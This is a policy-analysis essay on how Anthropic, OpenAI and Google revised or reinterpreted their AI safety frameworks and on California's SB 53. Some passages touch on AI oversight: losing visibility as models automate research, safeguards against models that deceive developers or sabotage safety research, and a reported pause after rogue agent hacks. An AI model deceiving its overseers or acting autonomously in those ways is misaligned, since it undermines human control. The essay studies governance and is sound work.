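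Anthropic measures the acceleration by whether the pace of progress has doubled. Progress in AI compounds, so doubling the pace means squaring a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain, which Anthropic calls the effective scaleup, of ninefold. Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if a developer achieves that in one year. Doubling the normal year's gain to 18-fold would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

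The policy also distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. If AI tools let every researcher do twice as much, progress may be much less than twice as fast, because some of the extra work will be less useful and experiments may have to wait for computing power.

Anthropic gave this explanation on 2 April 2026 in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1*, where it described the revision as mostly clarification, though with "some substantive changes" to the threshold. The test changed again on 8 July.

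| Part of the test | Version 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What progress must be double | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research | That rate, and also the fastest extended rate it has observed without them |
| Length of the observed period | Not applicable | At least three generations of models |
| What the trend must suggest | That it "could lead to even greater acceleration" | That it "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |
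| Role of automation | Plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling | The same |

Each of the July changes makes the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic said people had asked about cases where overall progress was steady or slowing but still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. It answered that this would not cross the threshold, because the speed-up from AI might keep offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

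Suppose that during its best extended run before AI helped with research, a developer made ninefold gains each year. Chips then become scarce, and the yearly gain would fall to threefold without AI tools but stays at ninefold with them. Since 9 is 3 × 3, progress is twice as fast as it would be without the tools, so the developer has met the first part of the April test. It might still argue about whether the trend could lead to more acceleration. It clearly has not met the July test, which would require an 81-fold yearly gain.

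The July answer makes sense if the aim is to detect an explosion in capabilities, but it fits less well with another danger at the same threshold. Anthropic warned in the November 2026 investor filing that Zinner quotes that, as Claude speeds up its work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processts". That danger grows with the share of research that AI does, even if the overall pace stays level. The developer in the example depends on AI for half its progress, and its staff may already struggle to follow what the systems are doing, yet it has not met the threshold for recording and checking all that work.

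Versions 3.2 and 3.3 came between these two, and Anthropic's changelog records no change to the research threshold in either. The April wording therefore applied from 2 April to 7 July, including when the Mythos-class models went on general release in June. Whether Anthropic should have declared those models over the threshold at release depends on that wording, which is the easier test.

### The novel weapons threshold of May 2026

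In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for models that help people develop new chemical or biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as an expert team with moderate resources, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Now it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Its help must enable a well-funded team to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon when the team would otherwise have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. But the weapon now need only be comparable to COVID-19 in its consequences.

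Anthropic said the new wording would better track the threat it was concerned about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* discusses the change alongside the company's August 2026 Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic wrote that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, meaning real help beyond what they could get elsewhere, but do not meet the new threshold.

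"Significant uplift" closely resembles "significantly help" in the old text, so the models may have crossed the threshold that Anthropic removed in May. This is not certain, because the old threshold also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19, and the models might help only with lesser weapons. Anthropic could have settled the question by reporting whether the models met the threshold under each wording. The difference matters in practice because at this threshold the company plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model and draw up recommendations for governments on detecting such threats early.

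### From "not yet" to "met"

The August Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July, one week after version 3.4 took effect, and has a section on the updated threshold for automated research. The July wording therefore applied. Anthropic concluded that its models had not met the threshold. Webull reports that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements.

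*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private reports, which differed in tone. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If a year normally brings a ninefold gain, as in Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would bring a gain of about 76-fold, against the 81-fold needed for a factor of two.

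Zinner notes that METR considered it plausible that the models had crossed the line by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's own estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

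These numbers are evidence about Anthropic's motive in July. Its clarification ruled out steady progress sustained by AI, but the company was apparently not in that situation. Its progress was speeding up relative to its own past, which is what the new test measures. This wording was a poor choice if Anthropic wanted to keep the threshold out of reach. The switch from "could" to "seems likely" is more open to suspicion, because it gives the company more room to conclude that the threshold has not been met when the evidence is mixed.

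Anthropic's conclusion in August that the model was not over this threshold also exempted the company from the outside review that its policy requires for a heavily redacted report on a model over the threshold. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway. The Trust could have demanded a wider review, but The Next Web reported that the Trust had not asked for one.

Anthropic changed its position that autumn in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In the amended filing of 2 November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and that it had failed to notice an acceleration in time in the past. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*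 (2026), filed on 10 November, it deleted the sentence about current models and announced that it had determined the threshold was met. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Version 3.4 was in force throughout these weeks, and Zinner tests the filing against its wording. The choice of version does not affect the November determination, because every change in July made the test harder, and progress that passes the July test would also pass the April test. The choice matters only for earlier dates, when progress failed the harder test but might have passed the easier one.

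Both versions let Anthropic act on what it "observe[s] or expect[s]", and it based its determination on expectation. There is good reason to allow this, because benchmarks register faster progress only after the research behind it has finished, so a company that waited for proof could find that the acceleration had begun months before. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than results. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that the information could help other developers move faster. Zinner adds that the redacted material included forecasts for future models.

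Several duties in version 3.4 apply to a "highly capable" model, which means one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. Relying on expectation, Anthropic considered the threshold met on 10 November although, going by its system card of the day before, it did not consider its newest model to have met it. The rule on outside review may therefore not have applied to any existing model. The commitments that depend on competitors also cover a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently" develop. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination.

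### The activation and the delay

On 19 November, as Anthropic's shares were about to start trading, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy. Version 3.4 has no formal step called activation. The report most likely means that Anthropic had started applying the measures it lists for the automated research threshold, which would follow from the determination nine days earlier.

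Amodei announced a delay on 30 November, and reporters described it differently. Eadicicco wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as willing to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

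The two descriptions imply different amounts of protection. The danger behind the research threshold comes mainly from models used inside the company. Delaying pretraining would address that danger because the more capable model would not yet exist, but pausing public releases would not.

The delay came three weeks after Anthropic met its threshold, but the company's plans for that threshold do not include a pause, and Amodei presented the steps he announced as voluntary moves towards legislation he would like to see. The closest the policy comes to calling for a pause is a sentence, added in version 3.1, saying that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in situations its commitments do not cover. The company had also paused before. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September that it had stopped training some unreleased models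 for several weeks that summer.

The delay still counts as evidence about Anthropic's intentions, though how much the company gave up by delaying is hard to tell. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news and that it was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates at the time.

### OpenAI's rewrite and the Astra designation

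OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The April 2025 framework still governed this designation, because announcing a rewrite did not replace it.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at the Critical level even during development. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development". OpenAI had described safeguards for High models in an appendix, but in April 2025 it left the Critical standard for later.

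This makes the timing of the rewrite less suspicious than it looks. OpenAI could satisfy its old rule only by writing a further standard, and a model had now reached the point where that standard was needed. Anthropic's revisions, by contrast, changed a test that already existed. But the old text did give OpenAI an incentive to write the standard quickly, because the halt lasts until the standard exists, and OpenAI decides how demanding it is.

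In August, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet its stricter controls and continued work that did. On a strict reading, the framework's rule on halting called for a stop to all further development of Astra until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that it complied because the stricter controls were that standard, so work that met them could continue. The framework does not say where OpenAI must specify the standard or whether it must publish it, so an outsider cannot easily show that either reading is wrong.

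OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, although it had launched an updated model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November. If it did not, the April 2025 text governed both Astra's designation and its public release. To release the model under that text, OpenAI's leadership had to decide, with advice from the internal safety group, that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

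A later version will not change what applied in September, but it will show what OpenAI thinks a Critical model requires. If the new standard requires more than the company did for Astra, OpenAI will in effect have conceded that its August controls were incomplete. If it requires exactly what the company did, readers will want to know whether OpenAI chose the controls to fit the danger and then wrote them down, or wrote the standard to match what it had already done.

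### Evidence of a correction

The date of a revision proves little by itself. A company that tests a model against a threshold for the first time will discover ambiguities that nobody noticed when its models were far from the threshold, and it would be unreasonable to forbid it from fixing them. The company's reason for the revision, and especially when that reason became available, is better evidence.

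Anthropic based its reasons for the insider rule on how an attack would probably unfold, and those reasons would have applied equally in March 2025. It issued version 2.1 on 31 March, 44 days before version 2.2, and the changelog entry for version 2.1 does not mention insiders. Something must have drawn attention to the rule in the following six weeks. Anthropic may have discovered while preparing for ASL-3 that the rule served no purpose, or it may have discovered that it could not comply. It cites no new finding that would help readers choose between these explanations. The July 2026 change is better supported, because Anthropic describes the question that prompted it, and that question exposes a real ambiguity in the April text.

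The most informative evidence would be a result under the old wording. A developer that has corrected a mistake loses little by reporting that its model would also have passed the old test, or that it would have failed and why the failure would not have been dangerous. Anthropic came close to this in 2024, when it admitted that it had run a round of tests late, although its new version would have allowed the timing. It could also have reported results under the old wording for insiders in May 2025, or for both weapons thresholds in August 2026.

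An outside evaluator could check such a comparison without publishing company secrets. METR had access to confidential material for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of the February 2026 Risk Report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. With similar access, METR could report whether the new wording had changed the verdict. Internal records would also help, especially dated drafts and messages showing whether staff raised the problem before or after the company learned its model's score.

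Readers can also check whether the edits in a revision all favour the developer. The only substantive change in version 2.2 loosened a requirement. In version 3.3, Anthropic raised the amount of help a model must provide before the weapons threshold applies, but lowered the scale of harm required. In version 3.4, it made the research threshold harder to meet and showed unredacted reports to fewer employees, but also required itself to disclose every redaction. A mixture is mildly reassuring, though a company could add a minor restriction on itself to distract from a more significant loosening.

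The developer's later conduct is stronger evidence. Anthropic declared its research threshold met four months after making it harder to meet, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it rewrote the threshold to avoid meeting it. But the declaration is less persuasive because it brought no heavier obligations and because Anthropic made it in a filing where a company has legal reasons to disclose its risks fully.

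Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, was at first sceptical of its Risk Reports but came to think well of them because the company was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose (*Anthropic Risk Report*). That candour makes it easier to believe that Anthropic made the 2026 changes in good faith. It doesn't offer the same support for the change to the insider rule, which Anthropic made before it published any Risk Reports.

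A developer's motive for loosening a requirement would matter less if the change took effect after a delay. Anthropic could have applied the new insider rule only to models whose training began after 14 May 2025, and used interim measures for Opus 4 if that model fell short of the old rule. If the old rule was mistaken, this would have meant some unnecessary security work on one model. A delay would not have worked for OpenAI in August 2026, because its framework lacked a standard that Astra needed at once. In that situation the safer course is to keep the halt in place until the developer publishes the missing standard, so that outsiders can read it before the developer relies on it.

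## Unannounced edits and new readings of unchanged text

In the revisions described so far, readers could see that a rule had changed. But a developer can also drop a promise during a large rewrite without listing the deletion, edit a web page that has no version number, or keep the text and apply it differently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each faced complaints about such changes.

### Anthropic's promise to define the next level first

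Anthropic's 2023 policy defined only the lower safety levels. ASL-2 covered the models Anthropic had at the time, and ASL-3 covered the next step up. Anthropic left ASL-4 for later because a definition written so early "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". To avoid being left without rules, it made what it called an iterative commitment to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models", then ASL-5 evaluations before training ASL-4 models, and so on.

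The order matters because a company that designs a test after seeing what its model can do may choose one that the model will not trigger, even without meaning to. If the test was set beforehand, the company has to accept the result or explain why the test was wrong.

The promise disappeared in two steps.

| Version | What Anthropic promised about the next level | What it recorded in the changelog |
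|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 September 2023 | To define ASL-4 capabilities and evaluations before training an ASL-3 model | First version, so no changes |
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | To add the ASL-4 thresholds, and assess a model against them before deploying it under ASL-3 | Nothing about the old promise |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | To add any further thresholds while upgrading a model's safeguards | That it had decided not to keep the old promise, and why |

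Anthropic removed the words in version 2.0 and kept a weaker promise, that it would define the ASL-4 thresholds by the time it deployed an ASL-3 model. It no longer had to define them before training or specify any tests in advance.

Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 has eleven entries, and none mentions the old promise to define the ASL-4 tests early. In the closest entry, Anthropic explained that it had replaced prespecified tests with a written case that a model was far enough below each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and its most accurate tests changed often. A careful reader could have inferred from this that the promise had probably gone too. But Anthropic introduced the list as "the most notable changes", and in the same document it promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log", which surely covers deleting a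 central commitment. Anthropic could reply that this logging requirement was new and applied only to later revisions, since version 1.0 had required only that updates be "noted and reflected" in the document.

Anthropic first acknowledged the withdrawal 167 days later, in the changelog for version 2.1, under the heading "Iterative Commitment", the name of the withdrawn commitment. It wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

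Since version 2.0, an ASL had meant a set of safeguards, and a model could cross the weapons threshold without crossing the research one, so there was no longer a single "next level". This reason explains why Anthropic stopped defining levels in advance, but not why it could not write the tests for each threshold before training a model that might reach it.

The word "maintain" also obscures when the commitment ended, because it suggests that the commitment lasted until March 2025, while the text of version 2.0 points to October 2024. Readers who relied on Anthropic's website would have missed both dates, because Anthropic's summary of version 2.1 described "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds, but not the one it replaced.

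### What the critics got right and wrong

The deletion attracted wider attention only when Anthropic made it relevant by releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. That day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises, quoting the 2023 wording and objecting that the current policy did not publicly define ASL-4.

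An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could update its commitments at any time, since changes need the board's approval.

Obsolete later made two corrections. It added Anthropic's reply that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, and it clarified that the website did not highlight the change but a redline linked from the same page discussed it.

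The first correction was needed. In version 2.1 Anthropic had added a threshold for models that substantially help state weapons programmes, which it expected to require ASL-4 safeguards. Another threshold, AI R&D-5, covered a dramatic acceleration of AI research and required at least ASL-4 security. The numbering was easy to misread because AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security. But Obsolete was right to keep its main point, because the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations" and Anthropic had not put the evaluations in the policy.

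The correction about the redline is less helpful than it sounds, because the redline could not have marked the promise as deleted. A copy of Anthropic's version page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 has only one redline, which compares version 2.2 with version 2.1, and version 2.1 no longer contained the promise. Obsolete presumably found the March 2025 changelog entry, which is reprinted at the back of the redline. A reader made much the same point in a comment under the article, directing people to the bottom of version 2.1. Anthropic has never offered a redline between versions 1.0 and 2.0, which would have shown the deletion.

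Version 2.2 was in force when Anthropic released Opus 4, so releasing the model without meeting the 2023 promise did not break the policy. Applying the version in force when training began would help the critics only if Anthropic started training Opus 4 before 15 October 2024. Their better complaint is that for more than five months, someone who read only Anthropic's account of its changes would have had no clear sign that the promise was gone.

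Obsolete proposed that Anthropic flag any change significant enough to need the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That test would not exclude many changes, because the Trust only advises the board, and does so on every change. A more practical rule would be to list every deleted or reworded sentence in which the company had made a commitment.

### Other promises that went the same way

Comparing the versions reveals more deletions that Anthropic did not list. In 2023 it promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". In version 2.0 it promised to develop procedures for pausing and to warn internal stakeholders that a pause might happen, but did not mention finances. The financial promise was arguably more important than the procedures, since a company is unlikely to pause if it cannot afford to.

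Version 2.0 also dropped the 2023 rule about binding distribution partners by contract. Instead, the Responsible Scaling Officer would review major contracts for consistency with the policy. In the changelog, Anthropic gave examples of the "number of changes" it had made to its procedural commitments, but neither of these was among them.

Version 2.1 made a subtler change by splitting one of version 2.0's thresholds in two. The original threshold covered both models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security for both and expected to need protection against theft by states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". In version 2.1, it kept the stronger security for dramatic acceleration but required only ASL-3 security for models that could do an entry-level researcher's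 work.

Anthropic did record the split, describing it as separating the threshold into two levels and providing "additional detail" on the safeguards. This description is accurate, but few readers would guess from it that the expected security for one level had fallen. In the same edit, Anthropic promised to produce a written case about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals, which it had previously only expected to need.

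None of this proves that Anthropic meant to hide anything. Version 2.0 was a thorough rewrite, and a complete list of changes would have been long. But Anthropic wrote both the policy and the summary, and several of the changes it left out of the summary loosened earlier promises.

### Web pages without version numbers

Anthropic's policy has numbered versions, but developers publish many of their promises on ordinary web pages, where an edit replaces the old text and leaves no sign of the change.

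In early March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed several commitments from its transparency hub, a part of its website about its safety practices. Anthropic and other companies had made these commitments at the Biden White House in 2023. The deleted passages included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to do research on bias and discrimination. A passage on AI-generated sexual abuse images stayed up. Anthropic had not announced the deletion, but the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had noticed it.

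Anthropic responded that it remained committed to the 2023 pledges and that the hub still reflected its work on them. It said it would add a section showing where that work matched the pledges, to prevent further confusion.

Anthropic's safety policy supports this account. In version 2.1, published at the end of that month, the company still wrote that the policy "helps satisfy our Voluntary White House Commitments". It also replaced version 2.0's link to the White House website with one to an archive of the Biden administration's pages, which it probably would not have done if it were trying to disown the pledges. Careless maintenance after the change of government is the more likely explanation, although the timing, a few weeks after President Trump took office, made it easy to suspect a political motive.

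Anthropic made the pledges to the White House, so it could not have withdrawn them by editing its own website. The edit did remove a convenient public statement that journalists and employees could cite. If nobody had noticed the change, a later reader of the hub might have concluded that Anthropic had dropped the pledges or had never made them.

OpenAI made a smaller edit to a document more directly relevant to its safety obligations. When it released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, it wrote in the system card that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. After TechCrunch reported the line, OpenAI replaced the file with one that omitted it. TechCrunch added a note about the removal and linked to the old copy.

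The deletion did not affect any test or safeguard for GPT-4.5, and OpenAI had published a system card for the model anyway. But companies' promises often apply only to "frontier" models, and less than seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. The deleted sentence would have helped readers understand how OpenAI used the term, since OpenAI had first said that its largest model was not a frontier model and then withdrawn the statement.

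### OpenAI's reading of its cybersecurity rule

A dispute about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex involved no edit. OpenAI released the model on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without some of the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required.

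The missing safeguards were those against misalignment, which protect people if a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI's framework lists them among the safeguards to be in place before the company uses a model with High cybersecurity ability on a large scale internally. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it understood the rule to apply only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

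OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the model had not shown long-range autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including its internal safety group. Nathan Calvin of Encode had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. He suggested that OpenAI was calling the criteria unclear to avoid admitting it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

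Calvin has the better argument on the wording. The entry for High cybersecurity ability has no condition about autonomy, and a reader in January 2026 would have had little reason to assume one. OpenAI's argument is stronger on the purpose of the rule. A model that cannot work for long without human help is less able to carry out a harmful plan of its own, however good it is at hacking. OpenAI also discusses long-range autonomy elsewhere in the framework, as an ability it was still studying. This would have been a good reason to amend the rule, but it is weak evidence that the rule already contained the exception.

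OpenAI's reading also made the duty harder to check. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Outsiders could see from the system card that OpenAI had classed the model as High for cybersecurity, but they could not independently tell whether it had long-range autonomy. Under that reading, they had to trust the company's judgement about whether the safeguards were due.

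The dispute had potential legal as well as reputational consequences, because California's SB 53 had taken effect in January and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state attorney general's office, which enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so the complaint produced no public ruling at the time. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, which could settle the wording for later models but not what the old wording had required in February.

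If OpenAI had added the condition to its framework on 4 February, it would have complied with the version in force the next day. Critics would have complained about a last-minute revision, as they did about Anthropic's insider rule, but everyone would have known what the new rule was, and the argument would have been about whether it was wise. Anthropic was stricter with itself in 2024, when it counted its change to the placeholder tasks as a shortfall even though the rule was ambiguous.

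### Google's "experimental" release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. The company called the release experimental. Developers and paying subscribers could use the model immediately, and within days Google offered it free to Gemini app users.

On 3 April, TechCrunch reported an explanation from Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on the Gemini models. She said Google used experimental releases to make a model available in a limited way and gather feedback, and would publish the model card when the model became generally available. She added that Google had already tested the model for safety.

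Critics compared this with Google's 2023 promise at the White House to publish reports on all new significant public releases of models within the scope of the commitments. They also cited the commitments Google made in Seoul the following year. They considered the model deployed as soon as the public could use it.

Google had some basis for treating general availability as a separate stage before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had released several experimental Gemini models in 2024, and its February 2025 framework tied one internal safety review to "general availability". But the 2023 promise covered significant public releases, with no exception for experiments. Google had described Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model, and it is hard to see how offering it to anyone with an account could be anything but a public release.

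| | Date | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental release | 25 March 2025 | 0 |
| First model card | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| Fuller safety information | 28 April 2025 | 34 |
| General availability | 17 June 2025 | 84 |

The first card was two months early on Google's reading, but three weeks late if a report was due with the public release. Specialists also criticised it for giving little detail about the safety tests.

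The argument continued in August 2025, when sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to set a timetable for publishing safety evaluations. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Google could easily have published such a definition of deployment before the release, which would have prevented most of the dispute.

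Both companies had some support for their readings elsewhere in their documents, but neither explained its reading publicly until the release or later. Google's reading weakened its promise less than OpenAI's did, because it affected only when people would see the information, while OpenAI's affected whether a safeguard was required.

### How outsiders find these changes

The Midas Project found the deletion from Anthropic's transparency hub because it monitors AI companies' policy pages for changes. Simple software can download a page at regular intervals, compare it with the previous copy and alert someone to any difference. A person then has to decide whether the difference matters, since most edits to a company's website are trivial.

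Anyone who starts looking later depends on saved copies. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many public pages, but it does not save every page every day, and some sites block it. If the archive had copies from 15 June and 25 June, the invented developer's quiet switch to "qualified experts" must have happened between those dates (assuming it happened only once). The copies would prove that the wording had changed, but not which wording applied to the model's release on 20 June.

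Version numbers make documents easier to compare, but even a number and a date may not identify a single file. Anthropic has hosted two files of version 2.1, both marked effective 31 March 2025. One still has the page numbers from version 2.0 in its contents list and a stray link to a Google document beside the thresholds. The other has the correct page numbers and no stray link, but its contents list omits the changelog. The thresholds and the March changelog entry are the same in both, so this looks like a tidying-up, but a reader could only know that by comparing the files. Publishing a digital fingerprint of each official file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, would let people confirm that they had the same text.

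Automatic comparison works poorly when a company restructures a whole document. A redline of Anthropic's versions 1.0 and 2.0 would mark almost every paragraph as changed, and the missing promise about finances would be one deletion among hundreds. Listing each commitment in the old version and looking for its counterpart in the new one is slower but works better. It shows that nothing in version 2.0 corresponds to the promise about finances.

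Databases and reference sites save readers some of this work, but they can introduce errors. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, gives 19 September 2023 as the date of proposal and 15 October 2024 as the date of enactment. Version 1.0 was in force throughout the policy's first year, but these labels, which suit legislation, suggest that the policy was only a proposal during that time.

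Longterm Wiki's saved copy of Anthropic's version page, dated 20 March 2026, lists version 3.0 as current. Yet the site's summary above that copy still describes Anthropic as committed to halting or slowing development if its safety measures cannot keep pace, a general promise Anthropic had withdrawn on 24 February. A reader who stopped at the summary would have the wrong version.

All these methods depend on public text, so they cannot detect a change that a company makes only in its internal guidance. For example, Anthropic gave its staff a revised procedure for reporting breaches in February, but on 20 March the same saved page still linked to a version whose file name dates it to December 2025. For several weeks, employees and the public were reading different rules, and an archive of the website would have shown only the older ones. Outsiders learned of the gap because Anthropic mentioned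 the February date when it posted the new text on 24 March.

A new reading of unchanged text leaves even less evidence than an unannounced edit. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI's reading because OpenAI had published its reasoning in a system card, where anyone could compare it with the framework. Otherwise, outsiders might have learned of it only from an employee, a regulator or an evaluator with access to internal records.

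## Laws that require a developer to follow its own framework

Until 2026, an outsider who caught a developer ignoring its framework could do little except publicise it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and lets the state seek penalties if they don't. New York has a very similar law that starts in January 2027, and most leading developers have signed a European code with stricter rules on recording changes. The two state laws leave doubt about which version governs while a framework is being changed.

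### What SB 53 requires

The main duties in SB 53 apply to a "large frontier developer". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that first passed $500 million in 2026 would take on these duties in January 2027. Smaller companies that train such models have lighter duties, such as publishing a basic report with each release.

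The framework only has to apply to models above the computing threshold. This could become a serious gap, because a dangerous model trained with fewer operations would fall outside the law even if its developer qualifies. In its June 2026 proposal for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) accepted that dangerous models may come to need less computing power, and suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

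A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and how it updates the framework. The Legislature set no minimum standard for any of them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. But a developer has to follow whatever it writes down. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) tells staff at AI companies that the commitments in the framework are legally binding.

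SB 53 requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year, though the developer can conclude that no update is needed. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material". Replacing outside testers with company staff surely qualifies, unlike correcting a misspelling. Changing "will" to "expects to" ought to qualify too, because it turns a commitment into a forecast, but a developer might call it a change of style.

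SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither rule applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The penalty under SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a release that breaks three promises might be one violation or three.

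Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The law firm Steptoe notes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that private parties cannot enforce the duties, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. A journalist or rival company that spots a breach can therefore only report it and hope the state acts.

An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and added the good-faith exception. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a way to verify compliance, the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

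### Acting on a change before publishing it

Suppose a developer's published framework requires outside experts to test every frontier model for biological-weapons risks before release. On 1 March 2027 (day 0), the developer's leadership adopts a new version that lets its own staff do the testing. On 11 March (day 10), it releases a model that only its staff have tested. On 31 March (day 30), the last day allowed, it publishes the new version with a justification. The Attorney General then has to decide whether the developer was complying with its framework on 11 March.

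The wording of SB 53 suggests that the new version binds even before it is published. The publication rule applies once a developer "makes" a material modification, which implies that the framework changes before publication. If the old text stayed in force until publication, the deadline would do little, because a developer that wanted to use its new rules would have to publish them first anyway. The penalty clause refers to a developer's "own frontier AI framework" and does not specify the copy on its website. On this reading the release complied, even though the version on the website that day still prohibited it.

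The Attorney General could still argue that the old version binds. SB 53 requires the developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a single framework, so an unpublished text may not yet be the one it has to follow. The Legislature also told courts to interpret the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and wrote that it intended to create more transparency. Letting a company act under unpublished rules for a month fits poorly with that intention. The argument is reasonable, but it would leave the 30-day period with very little effect. No court appears to have ruled on this by early December 2026.

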